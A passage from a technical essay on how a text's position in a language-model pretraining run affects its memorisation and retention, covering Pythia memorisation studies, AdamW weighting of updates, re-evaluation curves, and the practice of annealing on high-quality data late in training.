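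Lesci and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the Pythia team to the different measures and statistics. They advise developers to place text early if they want to use it without the model memorising it. Stella Biderman, who led the work on Pythia, has since accepted that order matters. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe the 2023 finding as an initial null result and say that better methods later confirmed the original prediction. But the two tests measured different things, and the later one doesn't show that the earlier counts were wrong.

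### Which texts a model can recite

Only a minority of training texts pass the 32-token test, and they are not typical. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides them into three groups. Recited sequences occur many times in the training data. Reconstructed sequences follow a pattern that the model can continue, such as a template or a numbered list. Recollected sequences are rare and have no such pattern. As the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model trained, the number of sequences it had memorised grew more slowly than the amount of data it had trained on. The recited share fell over time, so the growth could not have come from repetition alone.

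Position means something different for each group. A recited sequence with 500 copies in shuffled data appears at 500 positions spread across the whole run. A model might complete a reconstructed sequence without ever having trained on it. Only a recollected sequence has anything like a single position. Recitation is the most common form of word-for-word memorisation, so position could hardly have made a difference for most of the sequences in the Pythia count.

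Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, asked how a recollected sequence stays memorised with so few copies. For each of six Pythia models, they sampled 32 recited sequences (more than five copies each) and 32 recollected ones (five or fewer). They compared these with 64 sequences the model could not reproduce, half of them frequent and half rare. They excluded code and text with repeated patterns.

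Their method splits the effect of an update on a text's loss into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of the update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the loss on the text changes when the parameters change. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would lower that loss fastest. An update with an alignment of 1 lowers the loss as much as an update of its size can. An update with an alignment of 0 leaves the loss unchanged, and one with a negative alignment raises it.

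In the one-billion-parameter model, the update from a recited sequence had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with that same sequence, compared with about 0.25 for recollected sequences and 0.18 for those the model never memorised. From step 256 onwards, updates from other data had a negative alignment with the recited sequences, and it became more negative as training went on. Other data was constantly damaging the model's memory of the recited sequences, and the repeated copies kept restoring it. For recollected sequences, the alignment with other data stayed close to zero, so the rest of training moved the parameters mostly in directions that had little effect on the model's memory of them.

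This protection is not enough by itself, because other data also had an alignment near zero with the sequences that the model failed to memorise. Recollected sequences responded more strongly to their own training than these did. Eichin and colleagues also found that other data did less damage in larger models, which fits the finding that larger models retain more.

The loss on recited sequences separated from the loss on the comparison sequences by step 256, and the loss on recollected ones by step 1,000, both within the first 1 per cent of training. The researchers conclude that much memorisation happens very early, but it is more likely that the recollected sequences were easier to predict from the start, perhaps because they shared phrases with more common text. One pass through the deduplicated data takes about 95,000 steps, so a sequence with five copies in random places has only about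 a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the first 1,000. Most of the recollected sequences had therefore probably not appeared when their loss separated.

A simple classifier predicted with 90.6 per cent accuracy whether the finished model would recite a sequence, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It used the loss on each sequence and the factors above, all measured at step 10,000. It had no information about when a sequence appeared in training, and the number of copies could not have helped it much, because the recited and unrecited groups had the same mix of frequent and rare sequences. Whether the model recited one of these texts therefore depended a great deal on the text itself.

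These findings come from only 32 sequences of each kind per model. The researchers simulated an update at each checkpoint by adding the sequences to a batch from the end of the training data, rather than locating the steps at which the model had actually trained on them. They estimated part of the optimiser's state and left out its momentum, the running average of recent gradients that AdamW normally uses. So the alignments describe the effect that training on a sequence would have had at a given checkpoint, rather than the effect it had during the real run.

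In *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, Leybzon and Kervadec (2024) reported more memorisation early in training and at the very end than in the middle. If they are right, sensitive text would be safest in the middle of a run, whereas Lesci and colleagues' results favour placing it near the start. The late peak agrees with the late advantage in the memorisation profiles. The early peak is harder to explain. It may be related to the strong immediate effects that Lesci and colleagues saw early on, or to a finding cited by Biderman and colleagues (2026) that models absorb text most readily 10 to 20 per cent of the way through training. But models may not retain that text until the end of training. The evidence for a late peak is much more consistent than the evidence for an early one.

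### How far the two results conflict

Most of the disagreement about Pythia goes away once average loss is separated from word-for-word recall. Suppose that a model's top choice for the next token in an ordinary document is right 45 per cent of the time, and that its errors are independent. The chance of getting 32 tokens right in a row is about 1 in 125 billion. If seeing the document late in the run raised that accuracy to 46 per cent, the chance would be about 1 in 62 billion. A gain of one percentage point is easy to measure when averaged over thousands of documents, but recitation remains so unlikely that the gain would not show up in a count of recited texts.

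The memorisation profiles show the same thing with real data. When Lesci and colleagues replaced log-probability with the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, most of the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared. Log-probability changes with every small shift in the model's predictions, while accuracy changes only when the right token becomes the top choice. The 32-token test is stricter still, since all 32 choices have to be right.

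For texts close to that threshold, by contrast, a tiny change can decide whether they count as memorised. Eichin and colleagues used the same models as the Pythia team but could not reproduce 10 to 20 per cent of the sequences on the team's list of memorised texts. Only a small fraction of the tokens came out differently, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software. Such differences add noise to any count of memorised sequences, although they should affect early and late texts about equally.

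Position can affect recitation as well as loss. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* measured both in OLMo 2 13B. Data from the final phase, when the learning rate falls, was significantly easier to extract than earlier data, even though the model had trained on it fewer times. Developers choose the data for that phase separately, so some of the difference could come from the kind of text rather than its position. The study also found that the two measures can move in opposite directions. Averaging the parameters of several versions of the model produced losses that suggested less overfitting, but more training text could often be extracted from the averaged model than from any of the original versions.

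The Pythia result also depends on the developers having shuffled the data, which scattered the copies of any repeated text across the run. If a developer instead confines a collection to one stage of training, even heavily repeated text has a definite position. When Wei and colleagues did this in Hubble, models that trained on the repeated texts only early in the run scored lower on the memorisation tests than models that trained on them only late.

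## Why the optimiser weights some parts of a run more than others

Lesci and colleagues found that early texts have strong immediate effects and that late texts leave the larger trace at the end of training. They suggested that the learning rate explains both findings. The update rule of AdamW makes this suggestion precise. Before the run begins, we can use the learning-rate schedule and the weight decay to calculate how much each step will contribute directly to the final parameters.

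### From the update rule to a weighted sum

At every step, AdamW shrinks each parameter slightly and then moves it in a direction that should lower the loss:

new θ = (1 − ηλ) × old θ − η × g

Here θ is a parameter, η is the learning rate, and λ is the weight decay, which developers of language models typically set to 0.1. The rescaled gradient g is a running average of recent gradients divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. This division keeps the size of g at roughly 1 however large the raw gradient is, so the learning rate largely determines how far the parameter moves.

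Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, showed that the rule is a moving average in disguise. If x stands for −g/λ, then:

new θ = (1 − ηλ) × old θ + ηλ × x

The parameters of a model trained with AdamW are a running average of its past updates. To explain forgetting, Jagielski and colleagues used a simple learner that followed a rule of the same form.

To find the weight of a single update in the finished model, we can follow it through the run. The update from step i enters with a share of ηᵢλ, where ηᵢ is the learning rate at that step. Every later step then multiplies that share by a number slightly below 1. After the last step, T, what remains is:

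weight of update i = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

*Straight to Zero* shows that, for any schedule, the weights of all the updates and the remaining share of the random starting parameters add up to 1. A schedule that gives more weight to one part of the run must therefore give less to another.

A high learning rate raises the weight of the current update and lowers the weight of every earlier one, as Lesci and colleagues supposed. Because ηλ is tiny, the long product is very close to e^(−λS), where S is the sum of all the later learning rates. How much an update has shrunk therefore depends on S.

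### A worked example

In a run of 100,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 and no warmup, the product of the learning rate and weight decay, ηλ, is 0.0001 at the peak rate, so each step at that rate removes one ten-thousandth of every earlier contribution.

If the rate stays constant, an update from the midpoint goes through 50,000 of these reductions, so it counts about 0.7 per cent as much as the last update (0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.007). The final tenth of the run carries 63 per cent of the total weight.

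Now suppose the rate falls in a straight line to zero. Let u be the fraction of the run that remains after a given step, so that the learning rate there is 0.001 × u. The later learning rates add up to 50u², and multiplying by the weight decay gives 5u². The weight of the update is then proportional to:

u × exp(−5u²)

The factor u comes from the update's own learning rate, and the exponential comes from the shrinking that follows. Their product is largest when 10u² = 1, or u is about 0.32, which is about 68 per cent of the way through the run. At the end of the run, the weight is zero because the learning rate is zero.

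The table compares these two schedules with one that cuts the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70 per cent of the run. Each number is a weight, given as a percentage of the largest weight under the same schedule.

| Position in the run | Constant rate | Linear decay to zero | Drop to 1% of peak at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 75 | 14 |
| 68% | 4 | 100 | 82 |
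| 80% | 14 | 85 | 1 |
| 90% | 37 | 50 | 1 |
| 99% | 90 | 5 | 1 |
| End | 100 | 0 | 1 |

Under linear decay, the final tenth of the run carries only 5 per cent of the total weight. A developer who saves the best data for the last few steps may therefore give it the strongest position in the run or one of the weakest. Luo et al. (2026) raise the same concern in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, based on 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens.

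### The AdamW timescale

The quantity 1/(ηλ) is roughly the number of steps over which the average extends. In the example it is 10,000 steps, after which an update at a constant rate has shrunk to 37 per cent of its original share. To compare runs of different lengths, researchers divide this by the total number of steps, which is the total number of tokens divided by the number in each batch. This gives the AdamW timescale:

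τ = batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × total tokens)

The timescale in the example is 0.1, or a tenth of the run. When the learning rate changes during training, the formula uses the peak rate. If the rate decays linearly to zero, the largest weight falls at a fraction 1 − √τ of the way through the run, where τ is the timescale. That is 84 per cent of the way through for a timescale of 0.025 and 37 per cent for 0.4.

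Doubling the learning rate, doubling the weight decay or halving the batch size each halves the timescale. Wang and Aitchison studied an idealised network whose output stays the same when all its parameters are scaled by the same factor. They proved that two such networks produce matching outputs throughout training if they have the same product of learning rate and weight decay (ηλ) at every step, and the same ratio of initial learning rate to initial parameter size. The theorem also requires adjusting a small constant that AdamW uses to avoid dividing by zero. Real language models are only partly unaffected by this scaling.

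A longer timescale isn't always better. In tests on image classifiers and a 124-million-parameter language model, Wang and Aitchison found that the best timescale, measured in passes through the data, changed little as the dataset grew. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that for larger language models, the best timescale depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. As that ratio rises, the best timescale becomes a smaller fraction of the run, so a model that trains for longer should forget a larger share of its data.

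*Straight to Zero* gives a reason why some forgetting helps. Early in training, the model has to move away from its random starting point, and updates computed when it could barely predict anything are of little value later. After that, the main obstacle is gradient noise, which averages out if the final parameters combine many updates. Linear decay of the learning rate helps with both, because a high rate early on reduces the influence of the starting point and a falling rate spreads the weight over updates from much of the later run. In one comparison, a 610-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter with linear decay to zero reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with decay to a tenth of the peak rate.

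### Testing the weights on real training data

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested whether the weights predict what a model retains. The three researchers work at Cerebras, a company that makes computers for AI. They trained a model, froze it and measured its loss on every training batch in the original order:

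re-evaluation loss at step t = loss of the final model on the batch from step t

A re-evaluation curve plots the finished model's loss on each training batch, whereas an ordinary training curve plots the loss at the point in training when the model processed that batch. If the developers shuffled the data, early and late batches are equally difficult on average, so any slope or dip in the re-evaluation curve comes from position. Where the model has forgotten the batches, its loss on them is about the same as on text it wasn't trained on. Lesci and colleagues obtained similar information for Pythia from their memorisation profiles, but they had to use the settings Pythia's developers had chosen.

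*Straight to Zero* reports an early version of the experiment, using 610-million-parameter models. When the learning rate stayed constant or fell to a tenth of its peak, the models fitted the last part of their training data unusually closely. When it decayed linearly to zero, loss was lowest on data seen slightly before the end, as expected given that the last updates shrink.

Bergsma and colleagues then produced about 600 curves from models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, trained on between 20 and 1,280 tokens per parameter. In one set of runs they varied the batch size, the learning rate and the weight decay separately, each over a sixteenfold range. Curves with the same timescale had nearly the same shape, whichever setting the researchers had changed. A longer timescale moved the lowest point, or valley, earlier in the run. Curves from a 111-million-parameter model and a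 3.3-billion-parameter model also aligned when the models had the same timescale and tokens per parameter, although the larger model used about a thousand times as much computation.

More tokens per parameter moved the valley slightly later and made it shallower, so position should matter most for models that see relatively few tokens per parameter. The timescale mostly changed the valley's width. With a short timescale, the model retained a narrow band of data strongly, and with a long one it retained a wide band more weakly. The drop in loss, added up over the whole run, stayed about the same.

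Momentum, the averaging of recent gradients inside AdamW, had little effect on the shape of the curve. Turning it off raised the loss but left the valley in nearly the same place. With the timescale fixed, batches of up to 2,016 sequences gave similarly shaped curves, but batches of 8,064 gave a clearly different one. Each example in a batch that large has less influence on the update, so there is less to gain from choosing where to place it.

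The researchers also tested mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. With 32 experts, each expert receives 1/32 of the tokens. These models had earlier and deeper valleys than ordinary ones, as if they had trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Many of the largest current models use this design, so their retention may depend more on position than you would expect from their total token counts.

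### Why the best position comes later than the weights imply

The weights predicted where the dips in re-evaluation loss would appear but not how deep they would be. This was clearest in runs where the learning rate rose and fell several times. Wherever the rate had reached zero, the loss returned to the level of forgotten text, as the weights predicted. It dipped between those points, but the dips early in the run were much shallower than predicted.

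Bergsma and colleagues therefore added a term for how much of the run had passed when the model saw the batch:

predicted curve = 1 − (weight of the update)^½ × (fraction of the run completed)^m

They scale the curve so that 1 means forgotten and lower values mean better retained. The exponent m sets how heavily the formula discounts early data. In the version of the paper that they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Bergsma and colleagues estimate it as:

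m = 1.4 × (tokens per parameter)^0.164 × τ^−0.45

They fitted these numbers only to the 111-million-parameter models, but the predicted curves still had a correlation of about 0.98 with the real ones for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters. A single fixed value of m gave a correlation of only 0.84 at 610 million parameters. The fit came from runs with linear decay, and it was slightly less accurate for cosine schedules until they refitted it.

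In the worked example, with a timescale of 0.1 and 20 tokens per parameter, m is about 6.4, and the extra term moves the best position from 68 per cent of the run to about 93 per cent. An update from the midpoint has three quarters of the largest weight, but the formula predicts a dip there only 3 per cent as deep as the deepest one. The first half of the run has 28 per cent of the total weight, but its individual batches should leave almost no trace.

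The researchers explain this with a simplified model in which the loss on each batch is a bowl, and training on the batch moves the parameters towards the bottom. If the bottom never moved, the model would always best retain the batches whose updates had the largest weights. But in a neural network, the best value for one parameter depends on all the others, so the bottom of an old batch's bowl moves as the other parameters change. The old update is still part of the average, but it now points in a less useful direction and may raise the loss on its own batch. The researchers call this minimiser drift. The bowl model explains why early updates should become less useful, but the researchers found the power of m in the formula by fitting curves.

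Two 3.9-billion-parameter runs give good evidence for drift. Both used the same 18 billion tokens, learning rates, batch size and weight decay, so the optimiser gave their updates identical weights. One model started from random parameters, while the other had already trained on 900 billion tokens. If only these weights mattered, the two curves would have the same shape. But the valley appeared only near the end for the model that started from random parameters, whereas it came much earlier and followed the weights closely for the other model, whose parameters had less far to move.

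### Placing code in ten different positions

A re-evaluation curve shows how well a model predicts text it has trained on. Developers usually care more about how well it predicts new text of the same kind, and retaining particular batches need not improve that. Bergsma and colleagues therefore tested performance on new text directly, using 610-million-parameter models trained on 50 billion tokens each. Of these tokens, 45 billion were general web text with no GitHub code, and the other 5 billion came from a mix that was 30 per cent GitHub code. For each of three schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich text in a different tenth of the run, and measured the loss on code-rich text that no model had seen.

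For every schedule, the best tenth of the run for the code was the one where the re-evaluation loss was lowest. When the learning rate dropped at 70 per cent of the run to a hundredth of its peak, the best position was just before the drop. An ordinary training curve would have misled the developer here, because loss on new batches falls quickly after the drop, which makes that period look like a good time to learn from the best data.

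With linear decay to zero, the last tenth of the run was the best place for the special data. This fits the formula, even though the timescale was almost the same as in the worked example, because the training-fraction term and 82 tokens per parameter put the valley at about 94 per cent of the run. The curve turned upwards in the final steps, so a developer with much less than 5 billion tokens of special data might do better to finish using it slightly before the end. The experiment could not test this, because it moved the data in blocks of a tenth of the run.

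A model trained on the same code mixed evenly through the whole run did better than every model with concentrated code except the best one. Spreading the data out is therefore a fairly safe choice if a developer cannot predict the curve with confidence. The gains were modest. For each schedule, all the losses, including those from a model with no extra code, were within roughly 0.15 of one another. Each position had only one model per schedule, but the agreement across three schedules makes chance an unlikely explanation.

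The low point of the curve was the best position for code, but putting code there also gave the models their highest loss on general text, because it displaced general text from the place where they would have retained it best. The low point seems to benefit any kind of text, so a developer who fills it with one kind gives up some performance on the rest.

The researchers could not use the curve to choose between schedules. Placing code in the last tenth of the run with decay to a tenth of the peak gave a lower loss on new code than many placements under decay to zero, even though the re-evaluation loss at that position was higher. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that two models can reach the same loss on their training data, one by memorising more and the other by learning patterns that carry over to new text. They recommend using the curve only to compare positions within a single training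 configuration.

### When the middle beats the end

Continual pretraining is a harder test of saving the best data until last. Bergsma and colleagues took the 3.9-billion-parameter model whose learning rate had fallen to zero by the end of its training on 900 billion tokens. They raised the rate again, then lowered it linearly to zero while training the model on 18 billion more tokens. Within this stage, they placed 1.3 billion tokens of a mix rich in mathematics. About 28 per cent of this mix came from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, compared with 2 per cent of the ordinary mix.

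The researchers tried two positions for the mathematics at each of three peak learning rates. The position they call "halfway" lasted 234 steps from step 1,980 of 3,303, or from 60 to 67 per cent of the stage. The other position was the last 234 steps. At all three learning rates, the model trained on the mathematics halfway through had a lower loss on new mathematical text than the model trained on it at the end.

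In the 610-million-parameter runs whose learning rate decayed to zero, the last tenth had been the best position for the data. The difference fits the drift explanation. A model that has already had much training changes relatively little over a short extra stage, so its earlier updates stay useful and the optimiser's weighting alone nearly determines the best position. The final 7 per cent of the stage also had very low learning rates, whereas the last tenth of a long pretraining run includes many steps before the rate becomes negligible.

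The effects were small, a few thousandths in loss, which is unsurprising because the mathematics made up only 0.14 per cent of all the model's training. The learning rate mattered as much as the position. The three peak rates were 1, 3 and 10 per cent of the original pretraining peak. At the highest rate, the model retained the mathematics it had trained on better than at the other two, but it did worse on new mathematics than it had before the extra training.

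Bergsma and colleagues also put the mathematics data into the original pretraining run, about 97 per cent of the way through, where the formula predicted the valley. This matched the best result from continual pretraining without the extra stage. They applied the formula to published recipes too, including those for Llama 3 and OLMo 2, but didn't retrain those models to check the predictions.

### Indirect effects of early data

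The weight of an update measures its direct contribution to the final parameters, but every update also changes the model used to compute the next gradient. Suppose an early batch teaches a model that quotation marks often signal a change of speaker. The model then makes different errors on later dialogue, so it receives different updates. By the end of the run, the early update's weight may have shrunk to almost nothing, while thousands of later updates still reflect what the model learned from it. *Straight to Zero* acknowledges that the moving-average view leaves out this indirect effect.

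*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) describes a method for estimating these indirect effects. The method works backwards from the last training step. For each text, it multiplies the learning rate by the gradient to get the text's direct effect, then corrects this for how a small change in the parameters would have altered all the later updates. By this measure, data from the warmup period had a large influence on the final model. Influence then fell to a low level and rose gradually towards the end of training.

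Bergsma and colleagues think the high early influence conflicts with their own results, and they suggest using re-evaluation curves to check such methods. But the two approaches measure different things. A re-evaluation curve, like the comparison between a document and its unseen partner, leaves out what the model learned from a batch about similar text in general. The backward method can include this effect. Its published algorithm has its own weaknesses, because it assumes plain gradient steps and ignores AdamW's rescaling and weight decay.

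The placement test suggests that early data has lasting indirect effects. All 30 models predicted new code better than a model trained without code-rich text, including those that trained on it only in the first tenth of the run. That tenth coincided with warmup and carried less than 1 per cent of the total weight. The benefit was small compared with that from the best position, but it lasted through the remaining 45 billion tokens of training.

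Eichin and colleagues use a method that divides what AdamW has learned among individual training sequences rather than whole batches. It also treats the actual path of training as fixed, so it leaves out the indirect effects.

### How much weight decay explains

Weight decay is too slow to account for most forgetting. In the worked example, 1,000 steps at the peak learning rate reduce an earlier contribution by about 10 per cent. Chang and colleagues taught OLMo invented facts, and it lost about half of its peak gain on them between the 10th and 1,000th steps. Other updates must have interfered with what the model had learned.

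*Octen-WebGR* (2026) provides independent evidence for this. It describes models that learn the identifiers of web pages during training and generate them in answer to search queries. The researchers retrained these models with batches between half and four times the original size, and forgetting tracked the sum of the learning rate over all steps, regardless of batch size. As that sum rose from 0.035 to 0.21, the 600-million-parameter models kept 67 to 72 per cent of an earlier gain, and the 4-billion-parameter models kept 65 or 66 per cent. A weight decay of 0.1 would shrink the parameters by less than 2 per cent over the same period, too little to explain the forgetting. The learning rate therefore matters mainly because it determines how far later updates move the parameters.

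This also fits what happens when weight decay is off. Each update's weight is then proportional to its learning rate, and Bergsma and colleagues found that the re-evaluation curve settled into a fixed shape instead of becoming flat. The timescale is still useful for predicting the shape of retention, since changing the weight decay clearly moves the valley, but it is less useful for explaining the cause.

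The weights don't determine how good the finished model will be, either. In *Straight to Zero*, a schedule that fell to a tenth of its peak learning rate spread the weight more evenly over the run than a WSD schedule with the same peak. WSD still had the lower loss, although the averaging argument implies that the more even weighting should produce the better model. The paper concludes that reducing the learning rate to zero has a separate benefit, perhaps because it lets the model settle into a low point on the loss surface.

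Results for AdamW may not carry over to other optimisers. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) tests a schedule that reduces weight decay during training, so that the parameters forget more slowly later in the run. In a 51-million-parameter model, the schedule had little consistent effect with AdamW, helped the ADANA optimiser increasingly as training got longer, and harmed the Muon optimiser in the longest runs. Bergsma and colleagues expect the weighted-sum derivation to work for most optimisers with weight decay, but tested their predictions only on AdamW.

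### From loss to dispositions

All of these tests measured loss, mostly on web text, code and mathematics. Bergsma and colleagues did not test whether models could recite the batches in the valley. They also did not compare how models learn different things, such as facts and reasoning, or instructions and stories. Their models had at most 3.9 billion parameters, and none went through post-training.

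The formula can therefore help predict where in a run a base model will best retain the text of alignment data. If a developer puts a million accounts of honest AI systems at the low point of the curve, the model will probably predict similar accounts better than if it had read them in the first tenth of the run. The low point would also be the right place for them if a disposition towards honesty depends on how well the model retains the accounts. But the disposition might depend instead on how the accounts affect the model's interpretation of everything it reads afterwards, which a re-evaluation curve would not measure.

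## Saving high-quality data for the end of a run

Many developers hold the learning rate high for most of a run, then lower it while switching to text selected for quality. The model usually improves quickly in this last phase, which developers call annealing or midtraining. Because both changes happen at once, it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. For example, Aksenova and colleagues attribute a sharp drop in loss near the end of the MiniLingua run to the high-quality data. But a lower learning rate reduces the loss even on ordinary data, and good data can help at any point in a run.

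### How the practice developed

Much of the current recipe dates from 2024. In *MiniCPM*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) introduced the WSD schedule and increased the share of instruction data late in training. In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues reported gains from increasing the share of selected domains at the end of training.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar approach. Meta annealed on a mix with extra high-quality code and mathematics, leaving out the training sets of common benchmarks. It also used annealing to judge new datasets, by lowering the learning rate of a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model to zero over 40 billion tokens, with the new dataset making up 30 per cent of the mix. OLMo 2's developers ran even smaller trials, which *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) calls microanneals. These tests take little compute, but they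 only show how useful a dataset is at the end of a run.

The table compares the late phases of six open models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the contents of OLMo 2's late mix. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Index-1.9B, a small Chinese and English model from the video company Bilibili.

| Model | Late phase, share of base training | Late data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
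| Olmo 3 | Under 2% | Includes instructions and worked reasoning | Ettinger and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.7% | Filtered web text, academic papers, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, instructions, mathematics | Bergsma and colleagues; *OLMo-Detect* |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 8% | More long documents, reasoning and agent records | *K2-Horizon* |
| MiniLingua | 10% | 30% high-quality text, 70% ordinary web text | Aksenova and colleagues |
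| Index-1.9B | 14% | More books, encyclopaedias and papers, plus some instructions | Li and colleagues |
| Loopie | 36%, if the data is used once | 28% fine-tuning-style data, 22% specialised data, 21% code, 18% synthetic web text, 10% mathematics, 2% web text | Gao and colleagues |

Developers don't agree on how long this phase should be. Gao and colleagues call theirs annealing although they dropped the learning-rate decay. Most developers keep some general text in the mix. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an anneal of about 50 billion tokens, half of them from web text the model had not seen before. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, general text makes the change from one kind of data to another less abrupt, and relying on synthetic data alone increased hallucinations in earlier experiments. Some developers change the mix in several steps. *Decouple Searching from Training*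 (2026) uses three stages, with more mathematics and code in each.

### The effect of the lower learning rate

Hu and colleagues tested the schedule without changing the data. They trained a 36-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and started decaying it from several checkpoints. The loss had been falling slowly, but it dropped steeply as soon as the decay began, and it ended at or below the loss from a cosine schedule. A decay over 10 per cent of the tokens was long enough, but 2.5 per cent was too short.

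The best decay length is different in other setups. *IMU-1* (2026) reports a training loss of 3.125 with a decay over the last 20 per cent of the run, the same as with a cosine schedule. Decaying over 30 per cent gave 3.172, and decaying over 10 per cent gave 3.234, which was worse than the 3.188 from no decay. These runs used the Muon optimiser for most parameters, so they don't directly contradict the MiniCPM result.

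Researchers often explain the sudden drop in loss by comparing the loss surface to a river valley. A high learning rate carries the model a long way downstream but also bounces it between the valley's sides, so the loss stays well above the river. Once the rate falls, the model settles towards the bottom. The measurements in *MiniCPM* fit this picture. During the decay, the parameters moved less at each step but the loss fell faster, and successive gradients mostly pointed in similar directions.

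If this explanation is right, much of the late drop in loss comes from progress the model had already made at the high learning rate. The lower loss is also not always an advantage later. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters performed better after fine-tuning when they were pretrained without decay.

### The effect of the selected data

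Researchers can isolate the effect of the data by annealing the same checkpoint on different collections of text. *KletterMix* (2026) reports this comparison for a 0.6-billion-parameter model already trained on German web pages. Annealing the model on KletterMix, a German collection that includes translated text, raised its average benchmark score from 38.3 to 39.4. Annealing it on another German web collection lowered the average to 37.6, which is 1.8 points below the KletterMix result.

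In a second test, the researchers annealed a checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B on about 12 billion tokens. Replacing a fifth of the data with KletterMix raised the model's average score on four German tasks by 4.5 points. The KletterMix data came to about 2.4 billion tokens, or 0.04 per cent of the amount the model had already trained on. The gain per token was large, probably because the model had trained on little German.

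Li and colleagues trained four small models, two with a cosine learning rate schedule and two with WSD, and gave one of each pair more curated data in the final tenth of the run. The WSD model with extra curated data had the highest average benchmark score, 38.10. Of the two cosine models, the one with extra curated data did slightly worse. Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs time to adapt to new data, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this. But the models with extra curated data also saw more of it in total, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of position.

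### The same documents in a different order

Luo et al. isolated the effect of position by training models on the same filtered web documents in different orders. A classifier had scored each document by its similarity to instruction data and popular explanations on Reddit. They trained some models on the documents in random order, some from the lowest score to the highest, and some from the highest to the lowest.

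At a constant learning rate, putting the best documents last gave a clearly lower loss on held-out high-quality text than random order. Putting them first gave the highest loss, and the loss rose as training moved on to poorer documents. But when the learning rate decayed to almost zero, most of the advantage of putting the best documents last disappeared. The researchers tried decays over 6, 18 and 37 per cent of the run, with several final learning rates, and found that the advantage was smaller when the decay was longer or ended at a lower rate.

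Their explanation separates the gradient into two parts:

update = −learning rate × (signal + noise)

Each gradient update combines a signal, the direction that improves the model on average, with noise that depends on which documents happen to be in the batch. A lower learning rate reduces the noise, but it also reduces how much the model learns from the signal. If the best documents come last, the model trains on them when the learning rate is lowest, so it learns least from each one.

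As a remedy, the researchers keep the learning rate high and average the parameters of the last six checkpoints, which reduces the noise because random movements partly cancel out. The table shows the average score on eight benchmarks, in per cent.

| Schedule | Random order | Best documents last |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay to near zero | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| WSD decay to near zero | 50.56 | 50.34 |
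| Constant rate, with averaging | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Averaging gave the highest score in the table when the best documents came last, but it did not fully replace WSD decay when documents were in random order. The differences are small, and individual benchmarks moved in both directions, so the ranking of the three schedules is less certain than the results for loss.

The benefit was larger in a test that resembled midtraining, with ordinary web text followed by a smaller high-quality set. Sorting all the data and averaging the checkpoints raised the average score by 1.2 points over random order with WSD. Sorting only the high-quality set gave no improvement, so the gain also depended on the order of the ordinary text. Luo et al. got their best result by combining averaging with a milder decay that lowered the learning rate to about a third of its peak. This beat the standard recipe by 1.6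 to 1.7 points.

*Puro-2B* (2026) uses a version of this method. Its developers trained with a normal learning-rate decay, then went back to a late checkpoint, continued at a constant learning rate with the data sorted by quality, and averaged six checkpoints from the continuation.

### The replay study

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, studied how to use a very small amount of valuable data. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, mostly general web text. Each model's target data was 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. They could repeat the target data up to 32 times before the model began to overfit, so in the basic midtraining recipe, this data filled the last 32 of 1,024 updates.

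The researchers converted improvements in loss into amounts of data. For comparison, they trained reference models with 4 to 64 million target tokens spread evenly through the run, and fitted a curve to the losses. They could then compare any two methods:

gain in data efficiency = target tokens the reference needs to match the new method ÷ target tokens it needs to match the old method

A gain of 5 means that the old method would need five times as much target data to do as well.

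Decaying the learning rate over the last 10 per cent of the run, instead of over the whole run, increased data efficiency on mathematics by a factor of 28. In both cases, the mathematics came at the end. When it began, the learning rate was about 3 per cent of its peak with a straight-line decay over the whole run, and about 31 per cent with the shorter decay. On average, the shorter decay meant that the model learned from the mathematics at roughly ten times the learning rate. The gain therefore includes both the general drop in loss from the shorter decay and the effect of larger updates from the target data.

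The figure of 28 is also less precise than it looks, because the reference models covered only a sixteenfold range of data and at least one of the two methods must fall outside it. The result is good evidence of a large effect, but I would not expect the same factor in another setup.

Kotha and Liang then compared midtraining with ordinary fine-tuning. For fine-tuning, they fully decayed the learning rate on web text, reset the optimiser's running averages and raised the learning rate again for the target data. For midtraining, they used a single schedule without a reset. Midtraining was 9.9 times as data-efficient for code, 6.4 times for mathematics and 2.8 times for instructions. Both methods put the target data last, so the advantage came from how the models were trained, not from the data's position. They suggest starting fine-tuning from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate falls,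 and ask developers to publish such checkpoints. Bilibili has released one for Index-1.9B.

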